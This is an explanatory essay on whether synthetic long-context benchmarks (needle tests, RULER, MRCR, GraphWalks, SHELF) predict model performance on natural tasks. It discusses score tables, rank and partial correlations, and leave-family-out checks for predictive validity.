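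These correlations describe models from around 2024. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), by some of the same researchers, also reports that some models with perfect needle scores have major weaknesses on HELMET's tasks. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) cites HELMET for the claim that RULER, BABILong and MRCR, a newer test, don't predict performance on applications. But the correlations Yen and colleagues discuss concern needle tests and RULER, so they are weak evidence about BABILong and MRCR.

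### What developers report now

According to *ACC* (2026), models have largely saturated needle tests and RULER, and major model releases now report MRCR and GraphWalks as standard.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) traces MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) to a 2024 paper. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user asks for essays, poems and other pieces, sometimes repeating a request. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, and the model has to reproduce the third one. Searching for "rain" isn't enough, since all eight poems match.

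Scores at the longest lengths rose quickly in 2026:

| Model | Length in tokens | MRCR v2, eight needles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1M | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512K–1M | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1M | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512K–1M | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512K–1M | 96.3% |

The first three results come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) and the other two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra also scored 100.0% between 256K and 512K, so the test is close to saturation even at lengths that were difficult six months earlier.

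A high score also applies only to the lengths tested. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reported nearly 100% on the version with four needles at lengths up to 256K tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* points out that this was also the limit of the model's context window, so the curve ended before any decline could appear.

GraphWalks fills the prompt with the links of a directed graph. One type of question asks which nodes link directly to a given node, its "parents". Another, called BFS for breadth-first search, asks which nodes can be reached from a starting node by following a given number of links. The score, F1, falls when the model omits correct nodes or adds wrong ones. According to the blog Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card of June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on BFS questions at 256K and 79.4 at 1M, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

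These tables are of little use for testing predictive validity. OpenAI's September release gives long-context scores for only two models, both its own. Two models can only be in the same order on two tests or in the opposite order, so a matching order is weak evidence. Settings can also differ between tests, as they do in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). On its generated test, needle tasks at 1M tokens, the model answers once without reasoning. On its natural test, AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions about company reports, legal documents and other real texts, the model reasons first and the score is an average over four attempts. A difference between the two scores could come from these settings as well as from the documents.

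### The case for generated tests

A generated test can show which part of a task causes errors. On GraphWalks at 1M tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on parents questions and 79.4 on BFS questions. The prompts are equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that BFS questions require following several links in a row, although the two question types may also differ in how many nodes the answer contains. These properties are much harder to vary one at a time in real documents. *Context Is Not Comprehension* (2025) adds that natural long-document tests take a lot of human labour to make.

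Generated tasks also have exact answers. Scores for natural tasks often depend on an imperfect measure, and errors in that measure lower the correlation with any other test. For summaries of legal documents at 128K tokens, ROUGE, a common measure that counts overlapping words, gave Llama-3.1-8B 24.7 and GPT-4o 23.8. Yen and colleagues instead had GPT-4o check each summary against the claims in a reference summary, which changed the scores to 38.8 and 53.5. This method agrees better with human judgment, but it still relies on a language model as the judge, and here GPT-4o was also judging its own summaries.

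The third advantage is early warning. Mistral-Nemo's score on generated recall tasks fell from 99.9 at 8K to 14.6 at 128K, while its score for ranking passages fell from 66.3 to zero. A developer who saw the first result would have good reason to expect trouble with applications. The warning can be false, as it was with Gemini 1.5 Pro's needle score. Yen and colleagues recommend using such tasks as a sanity check during development, which is reasonable because they are cheap to run.

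A measure computed on natural text can fail to predict performance on natural tasks. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, training only on long texts kept improving perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts natural text, but worsened performance on long-context applications.

### What generated tasks leave out

In the Lisbon example, the question repeats the wording of the needle, the text contains the whole answer, only one answer is right, and the prompt states the task completely. These conditions may not hold when a tenant asks a model whether a company may end a lease early. The lease may use "terminate" and "lessee" where the question uses "end" and "company". An amendment may be missing from the file. "Reasonable notice" may have more than one sensible reading, and nobody tells the model which document prevails if two conflict.

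Designers can add some of these difficulties by varying the wording, by leaving out the needle and accepting "not stated" as the answer, or by including conflicting facts with a rule for resolving them, as ArgGYM does. But they have to foresee each difficulty and define it formally enough for a program to check the answer. This is hardest for real ambiguity, because they have to specify which readings the verifier should accept.

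Language models can write more varied text, but this introduces other problems. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. After much work on the prompts, 73% of the negation questions and 89% of the quantity questions were valid. Researchers in the field tended to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's edits to human ones because its edits followed the guidelines more closely. But the generated versions were easier for models than the human ones and ranked the models differently, which a check of validity alone would not have shown.

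### SHELF and two natural collections

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tests directly whether a synthetic collection ranks models in the same order as natural ones. The task is to sort documents by subject, as a library does. A program chooses the subject, genre, audience and other properties independently, and a language model writes a document to match. The released collection has 62,899 documents written by 25 models. Their median length is 326 words, so the study does not test long contexts.

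Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The natural collections were 3,016 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and 4,924 catalogue records from LCSHBench:

| Collections | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61–0.98 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43–0.96 |
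| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86–0.99 |

The last row gives a baseline by showing how well two natural collections agree with each other. SHELF agrees somewhat less with either collection, but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

The scores themselves don't transfer. Bommarito trained a simple word-frequency classifier on SHELF, and it scored 0.88 out of 1 on SHELF but only 0.32 on Gutenberg. Synthetic text isn't the only reason for the drop, because a classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 0.21 on LCSHBench.

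SHELF is also easier than the natural collections, partly because its documents name their subjects more often. The subject's name appears in the first 200 words of 19.1% of SHELF documents and 6.1% of Gutenberg passages. Deleting words related to a document's labels lowered scores by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, while deleting equally many random words changed almost nothing. Deleting the label-related words reduced the agreement between the two rankings only from 0.870 to 0.831, so a surface cue can raise every model's score without changing their order much.

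Bommarito set a rule before running three more versions of the subject task, to avoid choosing a favourable result afterwards. The rank correlation had to be at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero, on at least three of the four versions and for both natural collections. All four versions passed, but they share the same documents and labels, so they aren't independent confirmations. The embedding models are also all small, with at most 596 million parameters, and the natural collections could test only the subject labels.

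### How to test a prediction

To check whether scores on a generated task predict performance on a natural one, an evaluator needs scores from many models on both tasks, with the same reasoning and length settings. Neither task should be so easy or hard that many models tie.

The first result to calculate is the rank correlation, with an interval obtained by resampling the models, because the evaluator wants to know whether the agreement would hold for a different selection of them. A single model can change the correlation considerably. In the HELMET results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fifth of 22 on generated recall and twentieth on questions about retrieved passages, and removing it raises the correlation from 0.64 to 0.76. Bommarito saw a similar effect when comparing two tasks within SHELF, where the correlation was 0.450 for the first nine models and 0.815 for all 24.

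Even a high correlation may show only that strong models do better at most things. To control for this, the evaluator adds a measure of general ability, g, and calculates the partial correlation between the generated score x and the natural score y:

```
r(x, y given g) = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / sqrt((1 − r_xg²) × (1 − r_yg²))
```

Suppose scores on a generated task and a natural task have a correlation of 0.80. If general ability has a correlation of 0.85 with the generated score and 0.90 with the natural score, the partial correlation controlling for general ability is only 0.15, so the generated test adds little to a general benchmark. If those two correlations are 0.50 and 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.72. For long documents, a good control is the same natural task at a short length, because what remains is mostly the effect of length. A noisy control removes only part of the influence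 of general ability.

SHELF has no such control. Bommarito did repeat the comparison without three weak models, whose inclusion could have inflated the agreement. All the correlations still passed, but the lowest was 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

The most demanding check is to predict the scores of models that played no part in fitting the relationship:

```
check_prediction(models):
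    for each model family:
        using only the other families:
            fit A: natural score from general ability
            fit B: natural score from general ability
                   and generated score
        predict this family's natural scores with A and with B
    return average error of A, average error of B
```

If B's errors are no smaller than A's, the generated test doesn't help. Leaving out whole families matters because related models tend to have similar strengths. HELMET's list of 22 models includes four Phi models, for example, and predicting one of them from the other three would be too easy. When designers select tasks by their correlations, a fair test also needs models other than those used for the selection. This applies to the generated recall tasks that Yen and colleagues chose partly because they correlated well with applications.

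An evaluator can also fit the relationship on older models and use it to predict newer models' scores on natural tasks, which is closest to how people use benchmarks. The prediction can fail even if the relationship was strong for the older models. As the Reasoning Gym experiments showed, training on generated tasks can raise scores on them with little gain on natural ones. If a developer has trained a new model on MRCR-style conversations, a relationship fitted to models without that training will probably predict too high a score on real documents.
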